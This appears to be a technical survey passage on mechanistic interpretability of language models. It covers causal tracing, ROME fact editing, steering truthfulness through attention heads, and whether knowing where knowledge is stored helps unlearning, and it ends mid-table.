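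Another approach examines the activations that a patch creates. These can differ from the network's usual activations, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Satchel Grant and co-authors, 2025) distinguishes harmless differences from those that activate hidden pathways. Rejecting every difference would be too strict, because swapping the third unit in the toy network also gives activations that no input produces, (1, 0, 5). A looser rule can miss parasite features, because the patched activations may resemble those for some other input. For example, the activations for "the man" with a plural verb may be close to the usual ones for "the men".

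Removing the patched part is informative only if the removal covers enough. Deleting the whole plane of the first two units in the toy network leaves the output at x, so the network can produce x without the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies in that plane. Deleting only that direction reduces the output to 0, which would wrongly suggest that the network needs it. The researchers who studied the carry removed both of its dimensions for a similar reason. Their checks can rule out a false candidate, but they can't decide between two candidates that both pass.

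*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not specify where each variable is. Its stronger definition makes location part of the claim by assigning each variable its own block of coordinates and requiring interventions on the block to match interventions on the variable. This gives a definite answer once the blocks are fixed. In the toy network, only the third unit passes if the candidates are single units.

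Researchers can often rotate the activations passed between layers without changing any output, so they have less reason to choose one set of axes there. They need evidence about which components write to a direction and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues calculated a direction in GPT-2 from the attention of the later heads that use the name's position, without training it to change the model's answers. Patching along it reduced the preference for the correct name by 111.5% and flipped 45.1% of answers. This supports the claim that information about the name's position passes through this point on its way to those heads. It doesn't identify one exact direction, because the DAS direction at the same point flipped 74.8% of answers.

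## Editing facts and steering truthfulness

An interchange intervention tests whether a chosen part of a network holds a chosen variable. Researchers who want to find where a language model recalls a fact usually don't know which part to test, so they have to scan the whole network. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for doing this, and a method for rewriting the fact in the weights.

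### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about and usually gets the answer wrong.
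3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but reset the activations at one token and one layer to their clean values. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The indirect effect of the restored state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. A large effect means this state carries enough information about the subject to bring back the answer.

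Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, or nearly half of the drop. Restoring states near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from those states.

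To find which components were responsible, they restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. They also restored a state in an early layer while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The state then lost its effect, which suggests that the information has to pass through the MLPs to produce the answer.

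Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. This identifies a type of component, a token and a range of layers, but no particular layer, since a window of ten layers could hardly isolate one. They also conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, in which case there is no single layer where a fact must be stored.

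### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues tested their account by rewriting facts in the weights. They treat W, the second of an MLP's two weight matrices, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the list of the MLP's hidden activations at the subject's last token, and the value Wk is what the MLP adds to that token's activations. To change the Space Needle's stored location to Paris, they choose a key k\* that represents the Space Needle and a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". They then replace W with a matrix Ŵ for which Ŵk\* = v\*.

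Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory and the columns of V their values. Assume that W is the least-squares fit, meaning that it minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ.

The edited matrix should minimise the same error while satisfying Ŵk\* = v\*. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for this constraint, the condition becomes

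ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. If C is invertible, then

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

Substituting this into Ŵk\* = v\* gives Λ = (v\* − Wk\*)/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). The change to W is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, which is why the method is called rank-one model editing (ROME). If C is invertible, the squared error is strictly convex in Ŵ, so exactly one matrix minimises it under the constraint.

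That matrix is unique only after the researcher has made four choices. One is the least-squares criterion, because many other changes to W also send k\* to v\*. Suppose an MLP has two hidden units and one output, the key is (1, 1), and the output for this key must rise by 1. Suppose also that C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the first unit is usually more active. The formula adds (0.2, 0.8) to the two weights. Adding (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) or (0, 1) would raise the output for this key just as much, but the four edits affect other keys differently. For the key (1, 0), they raise the output by 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 0 respectively. The formula gives the edit with the smallest total squared effect on the keys already in the memory. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text, so another sample of text would give a slightly different edit.

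The key k\* and the value v\* also depend on the researchers' choices. Meng and colleagues compute k\* by averaging the hidden activations over 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name. They find v\* by gradient descent, raising the probability of the new answer while penalising changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". This v\* may not be the only vector that would work.

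The layer still has to be chosen, and the formula does not determine it. Applying the formula to a different layer gives a different edit, which is also unique for that layer and may produce the same answer. So, as with LEACE, the edit's uniqueness is not evidence of where the fact is located.

On a set of false statements called CounterFact, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100% of cases in GPT-2 XL, and in 96.4% when the researchers rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer remained more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Meng and colleagues also tried edits at every layer and found that edits in the middle layers generalised best, peaking at layer 18. They took this as confirmation that the middle MLPs store the facts.

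### Does tracing predict where to edit?

The averages over many facts agreed, but tracing might still be wrong about individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs in a five-layer window around each layer. They also applied ROME separately at nine layers and measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits should work better in layers where that fact has a large tracing effect.

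They found no such pattern. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in edit success each measure explains:

| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

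These figures partly reflect ROME's success at almost every layer. Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain within most layers. But success at so many layers counts against the view that a fact has one editable location. Tracing also did poorly on measures with more variation to explain. For rephrased prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%. Tracing did no better when the analysis was limited to the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

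Inserting a false fact might be the wrong task for the comparison, so Hase and colleagues tried four others with four editing methods. These were erasing the fact, strengthening it, making the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy, and forcing the correct answer despite the noise. The last task closely resembles tracing, and it was the only one where tracing helped noticeably. Even there, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance than the choice of layer alone. For erasure, which matters most for unlearning, it added at most 0.3 points. The conclusion was the same with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a localization method that sets activations to zero.

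### Where information flows and where edits work

Tracing results may still be accurate for what they measure. Hase and colleagues defend tracing as a way to find which activations carry a fact while the model answers, whereas editing requires finding where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. These two questions had different answers in the two-unit network, where only unit 1 contributed to the output but changing either unit's outgoing weight could remove it.

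If editing and tracing test different things, as the defence holds, then successful edits in the middle layers don't confirm that the facts are stored there, although Meng and colleagues had used them as confirmation. The claim would have to rest on the tracing evidence alone. That evidence has been useful at a coarser level, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

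An edit may also override a stored fact without replacing it. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) tracked the word GPT-2 XL ranked highest at each layer as it completed "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, "South", the start of "South Africa", moved into first place at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already first at layer 24. The edited model seems to recall the new birthplace differently from the old one, though this is a single example.

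### Later tests of tracing

Later work has mostly supported the finding that tracing is a poor guide to the best layer to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that a follow-up study on more models again found that the choice of layer predicted success better than tracing did. *Golden Layers* instead proposes choosing layers by the gradients for the old and new facts.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. They moved a four-layer editing window through each model and compared editing success at each position with the tracing effect there. The rank correlation was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effect had faded. Faulty tracing probably doesn't explain the difference,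 because two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one on zeroing MLP outputs, agreed closely with tracing in both models. The correlations compare averages over many facts, so even the 0.98 doesn't show that tracing can identify the best layer for editing an individual fact, and Park and Jo select their editing layers by trying them.

The practical gain from tracing can also be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma 3, a model that processes both images and text. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% in the last three layers. The gap was larger on one measure of how well the edits generalised, at 75.0% against 70.9%.

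Researchers still use tracing for this purpose. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select six consecutive layers in each of six models. In Qwen3, one of the six, the peak moved from layer 8 in the base model to layer 14 after training to follow instructions, so a location found in one version of a model may not hold for the next.

### Located facts move with the wording

The traced layer can change even within one model, if the question is put differently. Benz and colleagues traced several wordings of the same fact in GPT-2 XL:

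| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |

They tried only a handful of facts and say the variation needs closer study. The results tended to fall in a similar region of the network, which fits Meng and colleagues' claim about a range of layers. But ROME edits one layer, and these traces don't consistently show which one to choose.

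The location is even less stable for individual neurons. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested the theory that a few MLP neurons, called knowledge neurons, store each fact. They used three methods to locate the neurons for several wordings of each fact. They scored consistency as the number of neurons located for more than one wording, divided by the number located for at least one. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent under all three methods, compared with 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold for consistency, but even the facts classified as consistent had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19 in Llama 3. More than four-fifths of the neurons located for such a fact therefore typically appeared for just one wording.

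Low overlap could just reflect noisy localization methods, so Chen and colleagues also erased the neurons by setting their weights to zero. When they erased the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact in Llama 3, the success rate was 0.34 for that wording and 0.04 for the others. For consistent facts, the rates were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons located for all the wordings together raised the success rate on the other wordings of inconsistent facts to 0.40. But it also increased the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 105%. Some of this damage may come from erasing more neurons.

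Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. A change of location between wordings isn't necessarily an error, because a different set of questions defines a different capability. But it matters for removing a fact, because the model may still give the answer when the question is worded differently.

### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

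Claims about where broader behaviours are located, such as truthfulness, face the same difficulty. Kenneth Li and co-authors made a language model more truthful by changing the outputs of a few attention heads, a method called inference-time intervention. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) re-examined this work by repeating the intervention with Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

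Wang and Veitch trained a probe on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model wrote its answers, they added a steering vector to each selected head's output, based on the average difference between true and false answers. Language models trained as judges scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. Wang and Veitch multiplied the two average scores so that a model could not score well by giving noncommittal answers.

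Under this simple intervention, the 16 selected heads did much better than 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and changing the random heads often had no noticeable effect. But the comparison favoured the selected heads, because the probes and the vectors came from the same activations. If a head's activations barely separate true answers from false ones, the difference between the averages is mostly noise, and adding it would achieve little even if a better vector for that head existed.

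Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. They used pairs of true and false answers and an objective that raises the probability of the true answer relative to the false one, up to a set margin. The edit adds

(a·o) Σ W_h b_h

to a layer's output. Here o is the combined output of all the heads in the layer, W_h is the matrix through which head h writes its output, and the sum runs over the heads chosen for editing. Training determines the vectors a and b_h. As a standard of comparison, they trained the same kind of edit in every layer with no restriction on the heads, which they treat as tuning the whole model.

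With optimized edits, the selected heads no longer had an advantage. Editing those 16 heads worked about as well as tuning the whole model, but editing the same random sets as before often worked just as well. Without that comparison, the first result would have seemed excellent evidence that the 16 heads control truthfulness.

Sixteen heads might give the optimizer enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch drew 24 heads at random and trained an edit for each one alone. Five of the 24 matched the whole-model result, and none of the five had an accurate probe. This shows that a very small edit can control how truthful the answers are from any of several places. It doesn't show that each of the five heads has all the information it would need by itself, because each edit writes through a single head but its strength, a·o, can depend on every head in the same layer.

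Editing the selected heads did help a little more than editing random ones when Wang and Veitch compared the probabilities the model gave to ready-made answers, instead of letting it write its own. They suggest that these heads may be linked to what the model "knows" rather than to what it says, but don't regard the result as rigorous evidence even for that.

### What a successful edit shows

A successful edit shows that changing a site is sufficient to change the behaviour. The more often the same kind of edit would succeed elsewhere, the weaker the evidence that the site is unique. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 heads were the true location of truthfulness, an optimized edit there were certain to work, and edits to other heads worked 5 times in 24. About 213 other heads would then pass the same test. A successful edit to a randomly chosen head would therefore be very weak evidence that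 it is the true location, raising the probability from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 214. With only 24 heads in the sample, the real share of successful heads could easily be half or twice as large, but the evidence would still be very weak.

To support a claim of uniqueness, researchers need to edit the same number of heads or layers at every candidate site, make the same kind of change, and optimize the edit for each site. The simple intervention on truthfulness met the first two conditions but not the third. Identical training settings may not be enough to meet it. Wang and Veitch found that edits to fewer heads needed a higher learning rate, and an unsuitable rate could make a good site look bad. Some of the 19 single heads that fell short may therefore be able to control truthfulness.

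Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits alone can't provide evidence of localization for any behaviour. Their experiment covers one behaviour in one model, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that success alone doesn't establish a unique site. Comparisons between sites can still favour one site, since He and colleagues found a single sufficient pair of heads for completing names in each of five models.

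The two studies used very different interventions. He and colleagues could only copy activations that a head had produced on another prompt, so a head that never carries the relevant name could not pass the test. Wang and Veitch used training to find any vector that worked, including ones the head would never produce. A wider choice of edits, like a more flexible alignment map, lets more sites pass, so success at any one site is weaker evidence that the model normally does the computation there.

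## Unlearning when the storage site is known

Wang and Veitch could control truthfulness from several unrelated attention heads, but they could not tell which weights training had changed to produce that behaviour. To test whether intervening at this storage site has different effects from intervening elsewhere, researchers have to choose the site before training. Several teams have done this to study unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model.

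An unlearning method uses two sets of examples. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, such as someone's home address, and the retain set contains knowledge that should survive. The ideal result is the model that training would have produced without the forget set. Retraining a large model from scratch takes too much compute, so most methods fine-tune the existing one to make the forget-set answers less likely while keeping the retain-set answers likely.

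Localized unlearning fine-tunes only a region that supposedly stores the unwanted knowledge and freezes the rest of the network. Its supporters expect this to do less damage to other knowledge. They also hope it will remove the unwanted knowledge from the weights, not just from the model's answers.

### Hiding and removing

A network with three weights is enough to show the difference. Suppose its answers to two questions, A and B, are

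g·s_A and g·s_B,

where an answer of 1 is correct. The weights s_A and s_B each store one fact, and g passes both facts on to the output. All three weights start at 1. Setting g to 0 makes both answers 0, and so does setting s_A and s_B to 0. No test of the answers can distinguish these two edits.

Further training can show which edit was made. Suppose someone retrains the network on question A alone, using gradient descent with very small steps, which keeps g² − s_A² constant. If the edit set g to 0, training ends at g = 0.79 and s_A = 1.27, and the answer to B rises to 0.79. If the edit set s_A and s_B to 0, training ends at g = 1.27 and s_A = 0.79, and the answer to B stays at 0.

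"Where is the knowledge?" can therefore mean three things for someone who wants to delete it:

| Question | Answer in the three-weight network |
|---|---|
| Where did training write it? | s_A and s_B, if training changed only those |
| Where can a change hide it? | Either g, or s_A and s_B together |
| Where does a change remove it for good? | s_A and s_B |

Anyone who has the forget set can teach it to the model again, so removing knowledge "for good" needs a standard. A relearning test trains the unlearned model further in this way and checks how much of the knowledge returns. A reasonable standard is that the same training brings back no more of the knowledge than it produces in a model that never learned it. If the unlearned model meets this standard, the test has found nothing left to recover.

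### Planting a site

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built an early benchmark with planted storage sites. Their sites consist of value vectors. The output of an MLP is a sum

Σ mᵢvᵢ,

where mᵢ is the activation of hidden unit i, and its value vector vᵢ is the list of weights leading out of that unit. They took 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each definition they chose a random 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors and trained only those until the model had memorized the text.

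Five localization methods were then used to search for the chosen units. The best one learned a mask that switches off as many hidden units as possible while the model can still recite the definition. When the site was 1% of the value vectors in Pythia-6.9B, the 1% of units that this method ranked highest in each layer included 37% of the site, and the top 5% included 76%. Random guessing would find 1% and 5%. A simpler method, which ranks units by the size of their contribution to the MLP's output, found 8% and 27%.

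Chang and colleagues also tested text that the models had memorized during pretraining, whose true storage site is unknown. Switching off the 0.5% of units that the best method selected made Pythia-6.9B forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average, but it also damaged other memorized texts. They switched units off instead of retraining them because retraining can succeed even in a badly chosen place. Their tests with planted sites showed that localization methods can partly work, but they did not try unlearning at those sites.

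### The same objective in two regions

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first tested three existing localization methods on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, using 10% of it as the forget set. For each method, they fine-tuned the 10% of value vectors that it ranked highest. In both models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct, fine-tuning a random 10% gave better results than any of the three methods.

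The methods might simply have chosen the wrong vectors. To rule this out, they planted the knowledge in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the retain set. This produced the ideal model, which has never seen the forget set.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set. These vectors are the storage site.
3. They ran the same unlearning objective twice, once on the storage site and once on an equally large random region outside it.

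The experiments used four unlearning objectives. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) directly lowers the probability of the forget-set answers. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers it relative to a frozen copy of the model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know". Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random direction.

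An unlearning method can always forget more by damaging the model more, so Lee and colleagues compared whole trade-offs instead of single results. They mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions and measured how well each mixture remembered the two sets. The score for a set depends on how much of an answer the model needs to see before it completes the rest correctly. Plotting forgetting against retention gives a curve, and a larger area under it means a better trade-off:

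| Objective | Llama, storage site | Llama, other region | OLMo, storage site | OLMo, other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The storage site did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. On a second measure, the quality of forgetting once the model has lost 5% of its general usefulness, the storage site did better in five cases and the other region in three. All 16 p-values were above 0.3.

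High p-values don't prove that the two regions are equivalent. The experiment used five random seeds, and the areas often varied between seeds by 0.01 to 0.02, so it could have missed an advantage of about that size. It does rule out an advantage large enough for localized unlearning to justify the effort of finding the storage site. A smaller experiment with synthetic personal records gave a similar result, with areas of 0.482 for the storage site and 0.473 for the other region (p = 0.44).

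### How the wrong region can do the job

None of the four objectives specifies which weights should change or by how much. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the Llama model on a more direct target, the output of the ideal model's MLP at every layer. Training other regions matched these outputs about as closely as training the storage site did. The storage site should have had a clear advantage, because restoring its vectors to their earlier values would give exactly the ideal model.

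The sum for the MLP's output suggests how this is possible. Suppose that training on the forget set changed each value vector vᵢ in the storage site T by δᵢ. An edit that changes each vector vⱼ in another region R by εⱼ cancels the effect on a token if

Σ mⱼεⱼ = −Σ mᵢδᵢ,

where the first sum runs over R and the second over T. Every token in the forget set adds one such equation, and every vector in R adds one unknown vector εⱼ. If the tokens' activation patterns on R are linearly independent, an exact solution exists. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units per layer, so a region of 10% could cancel the change exactly for up to about 1,400 tokens. The forget set has 400 questions and answers with more tokens than that in total, so the cancellation would usually be approximate.

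Unlearning can cancel a stored change on the forget set without removing it from the weights. Suppose training raised v₁ by 1, and a question from the forget set activates units 1 and 2 equally, with m₁ = m₂ = 1. Lowering v₂ by 1 cancels the stored change on that question. If a reworded question gives m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0.2, the edit cancels only 0.2, and the other 0.8 still reaches the output. Unlearning at the storage site can also leave traces, because unlearning objectives reward different answers rather than a return to the old weights.

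Lee and colleagues conclude that localized unlearning may fail because no single region is uniquely responsible for the knowledge. However, they designed their experiment so that exactly one region stored the knowledge, and changes to more than one region could make the model stop answering. They did not run a relearning test, so their results don't show whether either region is better for removing the knowledge permanently. They also note that training only 10% of the value vectors is artificial, and that the findings may not carry over to models in which all the weights were trained on the forget set.

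### Personal data in scattered weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about precise targeting. The benchmark consists of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, that have memorized personal data from 1,200 profiles of invented people. Each profile includes details such as an email address, a phone number, a birth city and a driver's licence number.

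They divided the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random mask, with no overlap between masks. Each mask covers 5% of the maskable weights, which are all the weights except those in the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers. Masks of 1% and 2% were too small for either model to memorize the data reliably. A training example containing one group's data changed only the weights in that group's mask. Ordinary text, which made up more than half of the 7.7 billion training tokens, could change every weight. Three of the groups form the retain set. The other three form the forget set, so its storage site is 15% of the maskable weights.

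Boglioni and colleagues also trained a classifier to test whether the finished weights reveal the masks. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) was 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing. A stronger classifier might do better, but this one found almost no sign of the storage site.

Even a perfect classifier cannot distinguish between training histories that end in the same weights. In the two-unit network, training changed both weights, but it could have reached the same final values by changing only a, with b frozen at 0. The methods that Chang and colleagues tested had more information, because they examined the units while the model recalled the planted text, and the sites were whole value vectors.

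### The LACUNA oracle

Boglioni and colleagues tested three unlearning methods. SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, can change weights throughout the network. AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME, edits selected MLP layers, and MemFlex uses gradients to select parts of the network. They compared these with an oracle that is given the forget-set masks and changes only the weights inside them. The oracle uses gradient difference, a simple objective that raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

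A localization score measures each method's precision. It is the probability that a random weight from the storage site shows more signs of change from unlearning than a random weight from outside it. A score of 0.5 means the changes are unrelated to the site. For email addresses in the smaller model, AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored 0.500, SimNPO scored 0.515 and the oracle scored 0.915. The last score is high by design because the oracle cannot change anything outside the site.

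The low scores also result partly from the design. The masks are scattered over individual weights, so about 15% of the weights in any large component belong to the forget set. A method that picks whole layers or modules will therefore get the same proportion whichever ones it picks. It could score well only by changing the right individual weights within them, and Boglioni and colleagues found no sign of this either.

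The next table shows the percentage of tokens in the forget-set answers that the models still produced correctly after unlearning:

| Data field | SimNPO, 1B | Oracle, 1B | SimNPO, 7B | Oracle, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 17.7 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Birth city | 6.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Driver's licence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Phone number | 1.7 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 11.0 |

The oracle caused more forgetting of email addresses and birth cities, but SimNPO caused more forgetting of phone numbers in both models. The difference for driver's licences was tiny. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points depending on the data field, while neither the oracle nor MemFlex lowered it by more than 1.5. MemFlex's changes were no more concentrated in the storage site than expected by chance, so sparing general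 knowledge doesn't require knowing where the forget set is stored.

### Leakage after further training

The strongest argument for precise targeting comes from a relearning test. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about invented people who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then prompted the model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set it revealed data about at least once.

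AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many people's email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer and the oracle leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, SimNPO and the oracle resisted the attack equally well. Both leaked driver's licence data about the same people, which suggests that some records are hard to unlearn wherever the changes are made. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model.

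This test has an advantage over retraining on the forget set, because the new training data doesn't contain the answers. Anything specific the model reveals must come from what it learned earlier or from a guess. Guessing is plausible for email addresses, which often contain the person's name and which Boglioni and colleagues describe as more predictable than licence numbers. Testing a model that had never seen the profiles would show how many leaks to expect from guessing alone.

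### The control that LACUNA lacks

Boglioni and colleagues take the oracle's results as evidence that precise targeting leads to real erasure. But the oracle differs from SimNPO in its objective, how many weights it can change, and where those weights are. Any of these could explain why it leaks less. The study does not test the oracle's objective on a random set of weights of the same size, so it cannot isolate the effect of location.

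The six groups in LACUNA together use only 30% of the maskable weights, so a control could apply gradient difference to a random 15% chosen from the remaining 70%. These weights store none of the personal data, so changing them would leave the retain set's storage site intact, as the oracle does. If this control leaked as little as the oracle, the benefit would come from the objective or from freezing most of the weights. If it leaked much more, the storage site would matter for removal.

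The two planted-site experiments also differ in other ways:

| | TOFU experiment | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Storage site | 10% of whole value vectors, all in MLPs | 15% of individual maskable weights, in attention heads and MLPs |
| Where training wrote the retain set | All weights | Separate masks |
| What unlearning at the site competes with | The same objective in an equally large region | Methods with other objectives and other numbers of editable weights |
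| Measures | Forgetting and retention | Forgetting, retention, localization and leakage after further training |

Where training stored the retain set could matter a great deal. In the TOFU experiment, the storage site and the other region hold retained knowledge equally, so neither has an advantage in preserving it. In LACUNA, the oracle cannot change the weights that store the retained profiles, while SimNPO can. Knowing the site may help more when training has already separated the data to remove from the data to keep, which is unusual in an ordinary model.

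*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports the view that separation matters. It compared models using the same data and unlearning algorithms. Models whose representations of the forget and retain sets overlapped less achieved better trade-offs under all three algorithms tested.

The results from the two experiments are compatible. In one, with the objective and the number of editable weights held fixed, unlearning at the storage site suppressed the answers no better than unlearning elsewhere. In the other, an oracle that used the site prevented some kinds of data from returning better than existing methods did, but the experiment lacked the control needed to tell how much of that improvement was due to the site.

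### The best place depends on the objective

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, came closer to a fair comparison on LACUNA's larger model. They tested ten ways of choosing which MLP weights to fine-tune, including random choice, and gave each the same objective and the same number of weights. They scored each one by subtracting the damage to other abilities from the amount forgotten. Random choice ranked ninth with the NPO objective and last with SimNPO, so the choice of weights mattered.

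The better methods can hardly have done better by finding the storage site. The methods choose whole value vectors, each of which has 4,096 weights in this model. Because the masks are random, the forget-set masks contain between 13% and 17% of the weights in almost every value vector. Whichever vectors a method favours, it therefore touches nearly the same share of the storage site as random choice does. The better methods must have found vectors that are good places to intervene for some other reason.

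Those rankings also depended on the objective. The method that ranked first with NPO ranked eighth with SimNPO. On a dataset based on TOFU, random choice ranked third of the ten with both objectives, which fits the results of Lee and colleagues.

Qian and colleagues also planted 36 sets of facts in Qwen2.5-7B, storing each in either the model's own weights or a LoRA update. Their localization method identified which of the two held a fact very accurately, scoring 0.981 on the same kind of scale as LACUNA's localization score. They then used NPO to unlearn each set in both places. Unlearning in the LoRA update gave the better result for 35 of the 36 sets, and the storage site was the better place for only 17, about as often as a random choice would be. This is a clear case in which the known storage site was a poor guide to where to unlearn, although the result may reflect how easy LoRA updates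 are to train more than anything about knowledge, and the study did not test relearning.

Many unlearning studies still find that localization does much better than random choice. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes that this is because these studies mostly remove factual knowledge held in MLPs, where the relevant components stay in place during further training, whereas skills that depend on attention move more easily. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the TOFU experiment also involved facts stored in MLPs, and a random region did just as well.

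### Editing where the model looks up a fact

Researchers can choose a region by its role in recalling facts even when they don't know the storage site. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages of recall. As in the account of Meng and colleagues, MLPs first look up a fact about the subject, such as the sport an athlete plays, and later components extract it to produce the answer. The stages correspond roughly to the weights s and g in the three-weight network.

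Methods that look for large effects on the output, such as causal tracing, often select extraction components. Guo and colleagues instead found the lookup stage for facts about athletes by training probes at every layer to predict the athlete's sport. They selected the MLPs in the layers where probe accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

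They then fine-tuned different regions of the models to change the sports they gave for 16 or 64 athletes. The regions chosen by causal tracing, by fact lookup and at random had the same number of weights. To test relearning, they retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This is similar to retraining the three-weight network on question A and testing it on B. Models edited using causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information, while those edited using fact lookup recovered only about 20%.

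These figures are better evidence against causal tracing than for fact lookup. In their results for every region, Guo and colleagues describe random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole network as "competitive" with fact lookup in this test. A region can therefore resist relearning even when no one has identified its role.

Other relearning tests did not distinguish between edits to different regions. When the edit changed the sport of every basketball player, all the edited models recovered the original knowledge completely, because a model that relearns half the players can infer the rest. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7%, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the attack was too weak. A relearning test is informative only if the facts are independent and the attack is strong enough to recover some knowledge that an edit has merely hidden.

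Changing the format of the question gave stronger support for fact lookup. After unlearning the sport of all basketball players, the models gave almost no correct answers in the original format, except when the edit was restricted to random components or to those that causal tracing selected. The results in a multiple-choice format were very different:

| Region | Correct answers, original format | Correct answers, multiple choice |
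|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0% | 77% |
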